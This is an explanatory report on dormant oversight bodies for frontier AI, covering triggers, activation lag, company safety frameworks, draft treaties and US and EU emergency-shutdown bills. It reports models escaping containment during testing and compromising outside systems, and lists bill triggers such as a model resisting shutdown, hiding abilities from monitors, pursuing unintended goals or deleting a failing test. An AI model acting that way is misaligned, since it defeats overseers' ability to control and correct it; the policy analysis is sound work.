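# Dormant oversight bodies for frontier AI: triggers, activation and the risk of acting late

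## What a dormant oversight body is and what it is made of

A dormant oversight body is an institution that a government, a group of governments or an industry creates in advance, but whose main powers stay inactive until a stated condition occurs. Until then it may have members, a budget and a small staff, but it cannot issue orders. When the condition occurs, it gains the powers its founders specified, uses them for a limited time, and then becomes dormant again. Governments have built similar institutions for cities in financial trouble, failing banks and disease outbreaks. No body of exactly this kind is in force for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), where the idea exists only in proposals and fragments of law.

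A dormant oversight body is appealing because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A dormant body would let a government do the slow work of building an institution now and decide later whether to intervene.

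### Frontier AI and the companies' own thresholds

Developers train an AI model on very large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The result is a long list of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. The same model can draft a contract, write software or plan an experiment. Companies that build such models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, places the United States and China far ahead of the rest of the world. Companies use new models internally before the public gets access, so a danger can first appear inside a company.

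Many developers have published a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The number of companies with one more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve frameworks. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises to act, and eight described conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

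OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. The company promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and to apply safeguards during development as well if a model reaches Critical. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had judged a model called Astra to be its first to reach Critical for cybersecurity, a threshold the company had written itself. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

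Outsiders can seldom check such a finding. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, including unreleased models, test results and logs. OpenAI does not publish the decisions of its board's safety committee, Just Security noted. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that company frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, have agreements with frontier developers that give them access other institutions lack.

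### Three arrangements that resemble it

A standing regulator always has its powers. It issues licences, inspects and fines, and companies deal with it whether or not anything has gone wrong. In August 2026 a Lawfare podcast discussed a plan, reportedly under consideration at the White House, for a standing AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. A dormant body can also sit inside a permanent one. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have a formal crisis role alongside their research, so the same staff would work all year and take on crisis duties only when needed.

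An emergency power belongs to an official who already has another job, such as a president who may declare an emergency and then act. It needs no new institution, so it is cheap to create, but the official may have nobody available who understands the models. Wilkinson and colleagues say governments could either create new contingency powers for AI or update the emergency powers they already have. Updating existing powers produces a dormant body only if someone also appoints the people and pays for them to prepare.

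A company's promise to act at a capability threshold looks most like a dormant body, because it has a trigger and a stated response, but Anthropic's experience shows how the two differ. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a binary trigger in the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy: Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and that a threshold that triggers very costly measures gives the company a motive not to declare that a model has reached it. A footnote in the old policy had also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards.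 Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Other companies have kept similar flexibility. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

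Company frameworks can have real consequences. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company pointed to a recent security incident and early evidence about Astra. But OpenAI chose when to start the pause and gave no end date. Under a dormant body, outsiders would decide whether a developer had crossed a threshold, and the developer could not change that threshold. An overseer within the company's own structure gives weaker protection. Anthropic has a trust with a role in its governance, but shareholders keep powers to override the trust's decisions (Tech Policy Press, *What AI companies can learn from the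 Oversight Board*). Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that third-party governance of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its safety recommendations for the industry.

### The six parts of a design

The designers of a dormant body must decide what activates it, who declares it active, what it keeps ready beforehand, what it may do once active, who reviews its actions, and how it returns to dormancy. For example, suppose a legislature creates a five-member Model Suspension Panel that may order a developer to suspend an AI model after a confirmed loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set.

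Roughly similar incidents have happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures of their own (LawAI, 2026).

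The condition that activates the panel is its trigger. The law might require a finding that a model got past the controls meant to contain it and operated without authorisation on computers other than the developer's. This is a judgement trigger, because a named person or panel must decide whether the described situation exists. The legislature could instead write a numerical trigger, which operates when a measured quantity crosses a fixed value, such as unauthorised access to more than 100 outside machines. Anyone with the logs can check a count. But this trigger would operate if a model harmlessly reached 101 idle web servers and not if it entered a single hospital control system.

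Existing capability thresholds often combine numbers with judgement. Under one of Anthropic's tests, AI research counts as automated if AI progress runs at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI. Someone must also judge it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, because no measurement settles that. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible, while xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and a legislature drafting a trigger would start with less information than Anthropic has.

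Someone must then declare that the trigger has occurred. In the example, the panel's chief engineer confirms the facts, and three of the five members must vote to activate. Together they form the activation authority. Wilkinson and colleagues favour automatic activation under conditions defined in advance, which removes the vote but still requires a person to establish the facts. A minister could make the decision and answer to voters for it, but would face pressure from the companies and from every ministry that uses their models. If the declaration were left to the developer, it would again have the motive to stay silent that Williams and Freund describe.

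While it waits, the panel keeps a standby capacity: eight staff, a budget, a right to read any developer's incident logs within a day, and a duty to rehearse twice a year. Access to the logs is the most essential part, because a body with no powers could not learn that its trigger had occurred. Only the body's main powers can therefore be dormant, and it must always have some power to obtain information.

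Once active, the panel may demand records and suspend one named model for 14 days, including the developer's internal use of it. The order has to cover internal use because the OpenAI models in the July incident were under internal evaluation, and closing a public service would not have stopped them. An order would achieve much less against an open-weight model, whose weights are published, because copies run on machines the developer does not control. Mistral told Axios that the enterprises using its open-weight models decide for themselves how to deploy them. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest powers of similar scope: rapid requests for data, temporary operational restrictions, and the use of international channels for crisis response.

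The developer may appeal to a court, which must rule within 48 hours. The order stays in force until then. A fast ruling matters to the developer because striking down a suspension after three months would undo very little of the commercial damage. The panel must also send the legislature its reasons within 30 days. Wilkinson and colleagues want judicial limits and strict transparency for any contingency power, so that governments can act fast while remaining democratically accountable.

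The suspension lapses after 14 days unless four members vote to renew it, and it cannot run beyond 90 days without a new law. The panel becomes dormant again when the suspension ends, so this time limit is its exit condition. The legislature could instead have required proof that the developer has repaired the fault, but a fixed date avoids the months of argument that such a requirement could cause.

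### Errors and delay

The panel can make two kinds of error. A false activation occurs when it suspends a model that posed no danger, perhaps because an employee had authorised the access but forgot to record it. A missed activation occurs when a model has escaped control and the panel stays inactive. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that false positives erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while false negatives let harm accumulate undetected.

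The panel can also reach the right decision too late. Activation lag is the time from the triggering event until the body can act, and much of it may pass before the members learn of the event. Suppose the developer notices the breach after 20 hours and takes another 72 to report it. The panel's engineer needs five days to confirm the facts, the members vote within a day, and the order takes effect four hours later. The lag is 240 hours, or ten days, of which the vote takes one.

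Changing the default would shorten the invented panel's lag more than faster voting, which would barely help. eWeek reported that under a rule OpenAI announced in August 2026, a process flagged by a security alert stops unless the staff who receive the alert confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. If the panel could likewise suspend a model provisionally as soon as a report arrived, and confirm the facts afterwards, its lag would fall to 96 hours, but it would also suspend more models that posed no danger.

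### The case for and against dormancy

A panel with eight staff costs far less than an agency that licenses every model, and developers whose models never cause an incident would hardly notice it. It should also be easier to agree on the panel before an incident than after one. Someone who expects no loss-of-control incident should also expect the panel to stay inactive, and so has little reason to oppose it. Mengesha makes the related point that people who cannot agree on how probable a disaster is can still disclose what they would do if one approached. Companies also don't know before an incident whether the first suspension will apply to them or to a rival, so each has some reason to accept terms it could tolerate.

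Wilkinson and colleagues add that negotiators in calm times can finish a draft and leave the most contentious questions, such as enforcement and the limits of sovereignty, for later. Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in 2016.

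The case against dormancy, however, starts with the fact that a body needs people, while a draft treaty can be stored at no cost. Mengesha expects too little investment in standby capacity because it benefits everyone a little but costs its funders a good deal. Without constant upkeep, warning indicators decay into periodic check-ins that give no warning. Officials and companies may then have the critical conversations for the first time during a crisis. The staff of a dormant panel would also have to learn from drills what an ordinary log looks like, which a standing regulator learns from routine inspections.

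Early agreement may also be hard to reach. Mengesha argues that companies resist codified triggers because vagueness preserves their bargaining power and their managers' discretion. The largest developers can also guess that most suspension orders would apply to them, which weakens the argument that developers will agree early because none knows whom the orders would affect.

A panel that waits for a confirmed incident cannot prevent the first one. It can act on the warning if that incident is limited, but a catastrophic one would leave it too late to prevent the harm. Supporters can move the trigger earlier by tying it to a capability threshold, as OpenAI did in *People must remain in control of the future*, its proposal of 30 November 2026 for shared standards. One of its principles would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive thresholds.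 Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, read it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. An early trigger is useful only if tests can detect a dangerous ability before it does damage and someone other than the developer can see the results.

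## Designs proposed for frontier AI

Proposals for frontier AI differ mainly on who, outside the developer, should decide that a danger has arrived. Some would have governments keep a draft agreement ready for the aftermath of a disaster, while others would put a permanent supervisor inside each company. None fully specifies all six parts of a design, and the exit condition is missing most often.

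### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect little binding international agreement until an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging, and they want governments to have draft "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" agreements ready for that moment. Such a draft has no staff or powers, but it could become the founding document of a dormant body.

Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for a draft agreement. First, states must settle its core, which includes its scope, main obligations, vocabulary, methods of implementation and general approach to compliance and enforcement. Second, the text must be modular, so that negotiators can pick the parts that fit a particular crisis and amend them later. Third, governments must be ready to enforce it through existing mechanisms, whether or not they also create new ones. For example, a draft might have separate modules on financial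 markets and biological weapons. If AI trading systems caused a crash, governments could adopt the financial module and give the work to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Wilkinson and colleagues think the board's existing crisis arrangements could extend to such shocks.

Wilkinson and colleagues' example of the Kigali Amendment is better evidence for early drafting than for a trigger. Informal talks alongside the formal negotiations let countries explore positions without committing to them, and having a draft ready sped up the final agreement. But no event activated the draft, and governments agreed only once their politics aligned. The agreement also amended a treaty that already had members and procedures, which frontier AI lacks. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that whether governments used any draft in a crisis would still depend on political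 will at the time.

Their proposed "red lines" come closer to a trigger. States would agree in advance on the kinds and levels of AI risk they consider unacceptable. A breach would allow international institutions to start a protocol, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. But the authors propose no specific red lines and do not say who would declare a breach. They also recommend national crisis powers that would activate automatically under conditions governments could develop from their national risk registers, but they specify neither the conditions nor who would activate the powers.

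Under the proposals for standby capacity, governments would fund AI safety institutes for their crisis role and place some of the institutes' staff close to political decision-makers. The institutes' international network would host rapid-response teams to diagnose threats across borders, starting with countries that already share intelligence. Outside monitors could also watch how models behave through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch trading before they inspect a firm's internal practices. Wilkinson and colleagues call such monitoring insufficient. It would have missed the July 2026 incident at OpenAI because that incident involved models under internal evaluation.

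The paper sets no time limit or other exit condition for the national powers. It describes the whole approach as second-best to an agreement among governments before any crisis.

A treaty can be drafted early without creating a dormant body. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), while conceding that governments lacked the political will to adopt it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. The treaty would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough guide to the model's abilities. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These rules would apply as soon as the treaty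 took effect, whether or not anyone had found a dangerous model.

### A treaty that pauses development on a finding of danger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have states commit in advance to pausing AI development if a stated danger appears. It builds on if-then commitments, which companies use in their safety frameworks, and would extend them to governments. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, credit Holden Karnofsky with giving the idea its general form in 2024: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Karnofsky argued, much as Mengesha does, that people could prepare in this way without agreeing on whether the danger was close.

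The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit organisation, proposed an AI safety treaty in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out its provisions. The parties would have to include the United States and China, and the rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test each model above a training-compute threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused.

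Under the treaty, a compute threshold would trigger inspection, while the pause would depend on a judgement. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold for the institutes to set. Agreeing on it might be hard, because the earlier proposals reviewed in the paper put the first threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The institutes would inspect large models all the time, so they would be standing bodies, and only the pause would be dormant.

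The provisions contain two standards of proof. The developer should convince the institutes that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the states must ensure a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts the burden to the institutes. Many test results would fall between the two standards, leaving an institute unconvinced that a model is safe but unable to show that it is dangerous.

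Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which standard of evidence to use. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and therefore wants tests that would persuade doubters, such as a randomised trial of whether a model enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, although they accept that nobody can yet provide the ideal evidence, an understanding of how a model reaches its conclusions. Righetti's standard would lead to more missed activations and fewer false ones than Miotti and Wasil's.

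In practice, each country's institute might have to judge that country's own models. Scholefield and colleagues note that the deepest tests require access and security clearances that a foreign institute may not get, so the institutes would need to accept one another's results. This gives each institute a reason to be lenient, because reporting a dangerous model stops its own country's developer while a more lenient institute abroad lets a rival continue. The treaty's verification measures, which include tracking AI chips and inspecting data centres, could reveal a secret training run but not whether an institute had judged a declared model too generously.

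The summary of the proposal gives the institutes authority to pause development, but the detailed provisions leave enforcement to the states. This could lengthen activation lag, because a government could hesitate after receiving a finding and the provisions set no deadline for acting. They also include no appeal and no rule for ending a pause. The institutes may ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level. The treaty could let development resume once the institutes accepted one, although Scholefield and colleagues do not propose this.

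### Controls that tighten as measured risk rises

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a standing coordinator that would impose stricter controls as measured risk increased. The proposal is modelled on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across a whole industry. In AI, for instance, a trick that defeats one laboratory's safeguards might also work on similar systems elsewhere before any single laboratory could respond.

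The system would cover models that laboratories use internally, which are often more capable than their public ones and subject to fewer rules. Laboratories, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to the coordinator, which would pass each report to a working group with a prepared response, such as isolating a network or revoking access. Mehta suggests that in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do the technical work. Neither has legal power to demand such reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. The government also redirected the center towards standards and innovation in 2025. This is a difficulty both for Mehta's scheme and for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which depends on national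 testing institutes.

The main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, an estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

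Mehta gives the example of Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 people use inside one laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy score is 0.70, because it can use many tools and work on long tasks but cannot deploy code by itself. Its reach score is 0.15, because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the autonomy score could be as high as 0.85 and the reach score as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses those upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and place Model X in the strictest tier. The rule discourages secrecy, since a laboratory that reveals less gets a wider range and a higher score.

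This result depends on the estimate of reach. Raising only the reach score to its upper value gives 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for the strictest tier, while raising only the autonomy score gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is below it. A model's treatment would therefore depend on whether someone judged that its reach might be 0.25 rather than 0.15.

A further measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail, with less weight for testers who lack independence or full access. Model X has 1,680 hours of testing, but the laboratory's own staff did 1,200 of them, so the weighted total is 588, below the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. The Alignment Robustness Score measures whether safe behaviour holds up under pressure and in unfamiliar conditions, and Model X scores 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75. The coordinator would therefore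 restrict the model's network connections, suspend its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and forbid new users or tools. The coordinator could reconsider the tier only after an independent evaluation, which gives the controls something close to an exit condition. All the thresholds are illustrative, and it is unclear whether anyone could measure the inputs reliably.

The coordinator would use the Capability Surge Index to decide when to tighten controls across the industry. The index combines how fast total ECAR has recently changed at the most important laboratories with two faster signals: models crossing dangerous-capability thresholds announced in advance, and rising scores on standard tests of autonomous work. Bank regulators use a similar measure, which compares credit growth with the size of the economy.

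Mehta combines slow and sudden measures because each has a weakness. If strict controls begin at a fixed number, developers can keep a model just below it, rush to pass it or conceal that they have passed it. A trailing measure, which reflects change over a recent period, makes a single well-timed release less useful but responds late to a sudden jump. The trailing measure would therefore set the ordinary level of control over a period of weeks to a few quarters, and a dangerous test result could tighten controls at once.

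Because ECAR's scales are relative, A scores would not change if every laboratory's systems became more autonomous at the same pace. The index would miss the increase, and the two faster signals would have to detect it. A single model's score could also fall while its dangers stayed the same. If a rival deployed a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, Model X's upper estimate would drop to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scales to move with the industry, but the coordinator would have to lower the tier boundaries to keep such a model in the strictest tier.

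Laboratories would also have reason to manipulate the numbers. Banks have done so by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models, and regulators responded by requiring that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes using standard tables to score autonomy and reach, publishing both the laboratory's score and the standard one, and requiring outside audits with penalties for false reports.

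The coordinator could also become a danger. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reports to spy on what laboratories can do, force them to help intelligence services, or punish those that are out of political favour. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board with seats for laboratories and civil society, court review, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

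Mehta acknowledges that the banking comparison has limits. A bank has accounts that auditors can check, and investors constantly reassess its value. If the rules fail, a central bank can lend money to stop a panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for an AI system that has spread out of control. The scores could also look rigorous without the conditions that make bank ratios useful. Mehta proposes treating the scores as estimates and testing them in pilots and exercises, which seems a good reason to delay attaching binding controls to them.

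### Response plans written in advance by companies

Zhang and colleagues propose adding capability thresholds to China's existing emergency system. The country's Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Under their proposal, China would require every frontier developer to have a safety framework. Writing the framework would be part of prevention, and regular tests for dangerous abilities would be part of monitoring. If a model crossed a threshold, the developer would apply safeguards it had already planned.

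Regulators could enforce the requirement through the approval that generative AI services already need before public release, by refusing it to developers that had no framework or whose models failed the tests. They would routinely check every new public service this way, but could miss models that a developer used only internally.

The proposal is less developed for the period after an emergency begins. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies could suspend public and internal access to a dangerous model, and that computing providers could cut off its hardware. They do not say which official could order either step, when access would return, or whether developers or regulators would set the thresholds. They acknowledge that companies that test themselves may report too little, and their own evidence supports this concern. None of the three Chinese companies that promised at a 2024 summit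 in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so by the end of 2025. Several Western signatories had also failed to publish one, so a voluntary version would be weak in both China and the West.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. For example, a developer's plan might depend on a cloud company shutting down certain machines, while the cloud company's own plan did not include that step.

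Filing a plan takes little effort, so Mengesha adds incentives to carry it out. An organisation with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. It could also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it did nothing. But Mengesha does not say who would rule on whether a trigger had occurred, so a company could avoid losing its bond by denying that its trigger had occurred.

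The registry would have no emergency powers, and each participant would activate its own plan. It would still give a dormant body useful standby capacity, because officials would know beforehand whom to call and what each organisation had promised. Mengesha thinks a first version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, and that it could begin in one country or between two. Companies might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, and people might mistake a complete registry for readiness.

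### An outside supervisor who can stop work

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need the power to stop a laboratory as well as the right to inspect it. It proposes placing an independent team inside each frontier developer, with the same access as employees. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the teams, so no company could threaten its own supervisors' salaries.

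The supervisor could stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. In an emergency the supervisor could order a short stop, which only the independent body could extend. The laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal. Unlike the other proposals here, this one would also have the supervisor record its decisions not to act and have someone review them. The record would help expose missed activations, which otherwise leave little evidence.

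The paper touches on all six parts of a design, as Mehta does, but leaves important details for later, including what evidence would justify a stop and how long one could last. It also gives the independent body two poorly matched roles. In the outline, the body's five to seven members judge companies' public statements about who holds control, without inspecting any models. Elsewhere, the body is expected to settle disputes with laboratories, define a complete safety review and extend emergency stops, which would require technical staff that the outline does not include.

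The paper proposes starting with voluntary publication, then moving to a contract between the laboratories and the supervisor, and eventually relying on law. It compares the contract stage to early American banking, when the New York clearing house examined its member banks and could expel those that failed, long before statute took over the task. But it warns that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A laboratory might accept small delays for years, but if the supervisor stopped a project that represented years of work, the laboratory could withdraw, reorganise itself or move the project to another country. Mehta's voluntary pilot has the same weakness.

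Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business, which would raise the cost of withdrawal. They expect this to keep willing companies under supervision, but not unwilling ones. They would also delay the contract's binding stops until a set number of laboratories had signed, just as treaties often take effect only after enough countries ratify them. This would protect the first laboratory to sign from losing ground to its rivals, but the others could block the stops by refusing to sign.

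A supervisor with strong powers could still act too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic behind the July 2026 incident in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The power to stop the tests would have shortened that delay only if the supervisor had recognised the problem sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each laboratory to publish how long it took to build a new system and how long an independent team took to check it, and to state in advance which checks must finish before the next major step. They set no safe ratio between the two times, because the length of a review does not determine its quality.

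### Where the designs disagree

The designs have broadly similar powers, but they differ in who activates them and how much of the institution exists beforehand.

| Design | Trigger | Activation authority | Standby capacity | Powers | Review | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National crisis powers | Conditions set in advance, with no details | Blank | Safety institutes with a crisis role | Data requests, temporary restrictions | Courts and public scrutiny | Blank |
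| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Finding of unacceptable risk | Safety institutes | Regular testing of large models | Pause in development | Blank | Blank |
| Macro-prudential system | Risk scores and test results | Coordinator | Permanent reporting system | Isolation, limits on use, audits | Oversight board and courts | New evaluation |
| China's emergency system | Capability thresholds | Unclear: developer or regulator | Existing emergency system | Planned safeguards, suspension of access | Blank | Blank |
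| Scenario Response Registry | Each participant's own threshold | Each participant | Filed plans and exercises | Actions each participant has promised | Audits of plans | Blank |
| Laboratory supervisor | Planned action on a published list; evidence standard blank | Supervisor | Permanent team in each laboratory | Stop on training, release or agents | Fast appeal, published overrides | End of a short stop, unless extended |

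Wilkinson and colleagues favour automatic activation, while activation under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on a declared finding. Mehta describes controls that tighten automatically when the Capability Surge Index rises, but the coordinator makes the final decision on how far to tighten them and need only explain it in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that rules move discretion into how a trigger is defined, measured and checked, rather than removing it. Model X is an example, since its tier depends on an estimate of its reach. Even so, automatic activation makes it harder to hide a decision to do nothing.

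The choice between national and international action depends partly on the danger. A national authority could stop one company's unsafe test without waiting for foreign agreement, but could do much less about a race towards dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would address that problem, but only if both countries joined. Mehta and Mengesha would start with separate national systems that use compatible procedures. This seems more achievable, though it leaves each country free to ignore the others' warnings.

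The proposals also differ, mostly implicitly, on whether the body itself should be dormant. The draft agreements of Wilkinson and colleagues could remain unused until a crisis. The treaty's institutes, Mehta's coordinator and the laboratory supervisor would work every day and hold their strongest powers in reserve. Daily work keeps them in practice, but it also gives officials continuous access to sensitive information. Mehta warns that a later, hostile government could inherit a reporting system that laboratories had built voluntarily. Leaving the emergency powers dormant would not remove that risk, because officials would already be receiving the information.

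## Triggers and emergency powers in AI laws and bills

Several American proposals from the second half of 2026 would let a public official shut down a dangerous AI model. The two most detailed are bills in the House of Representatives. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte sponsored the same week, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a similar power in its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

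In November, California's governor recommended in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A day later, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, described the bill as forthcoming.

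All five were still proposals in early December 2026. The two House bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. California may move sooner. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January. The European Union's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already contain comparable powers.

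| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Possible orders | Court review | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A "covered incident" has occurred | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | No stated standard | Proportionate action, up to shutdown | Company has 60 days to petition; no deadline for a ruling | No end date |
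| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Only after a final order | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| ARI blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior federal officials in named offices | "Substantial evidence", which a court must find | Halt, specific safeguards or recall | Government must go to court within 72 hours | 72 hours without a petition; a fixed period without a ruling |
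| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Serious and immediate danger" | – | – | Stop dangerous models | – | – |
| California recommendations | An emergency | "The state" | – | Immediate shutdown | – | – |
| EU AI Act (law) | Serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Evaluation of the model | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts | No fixed end |
| EU Digital Services Act (law) | Serious threat to public security or health in extraordinary circumstances | European Commission | Recommendation from a board of national regulators | Platforms must assess and reduce their contribution | EU courts | Three months, plus up to three more |

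A dash marks a detail that the congressional announcement or the governor's summary leaves out.

### Past incidents and future risks

The two House bills differ most on whether something must already have gone wrong. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
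- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the third requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that a program appears to work. A trivial fault would satisfy the trigger, but it should not lead to a shutdown because the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

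The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without such an exclusion, every successful safety test could count as an emergency. But the exclusion might also cover the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which happened during an internal evaluation. A government lawyer could reply that a model's attack on another company's systems is not part of the test. The bill does not settle the point, and a secretary might have to argue it during the incident.

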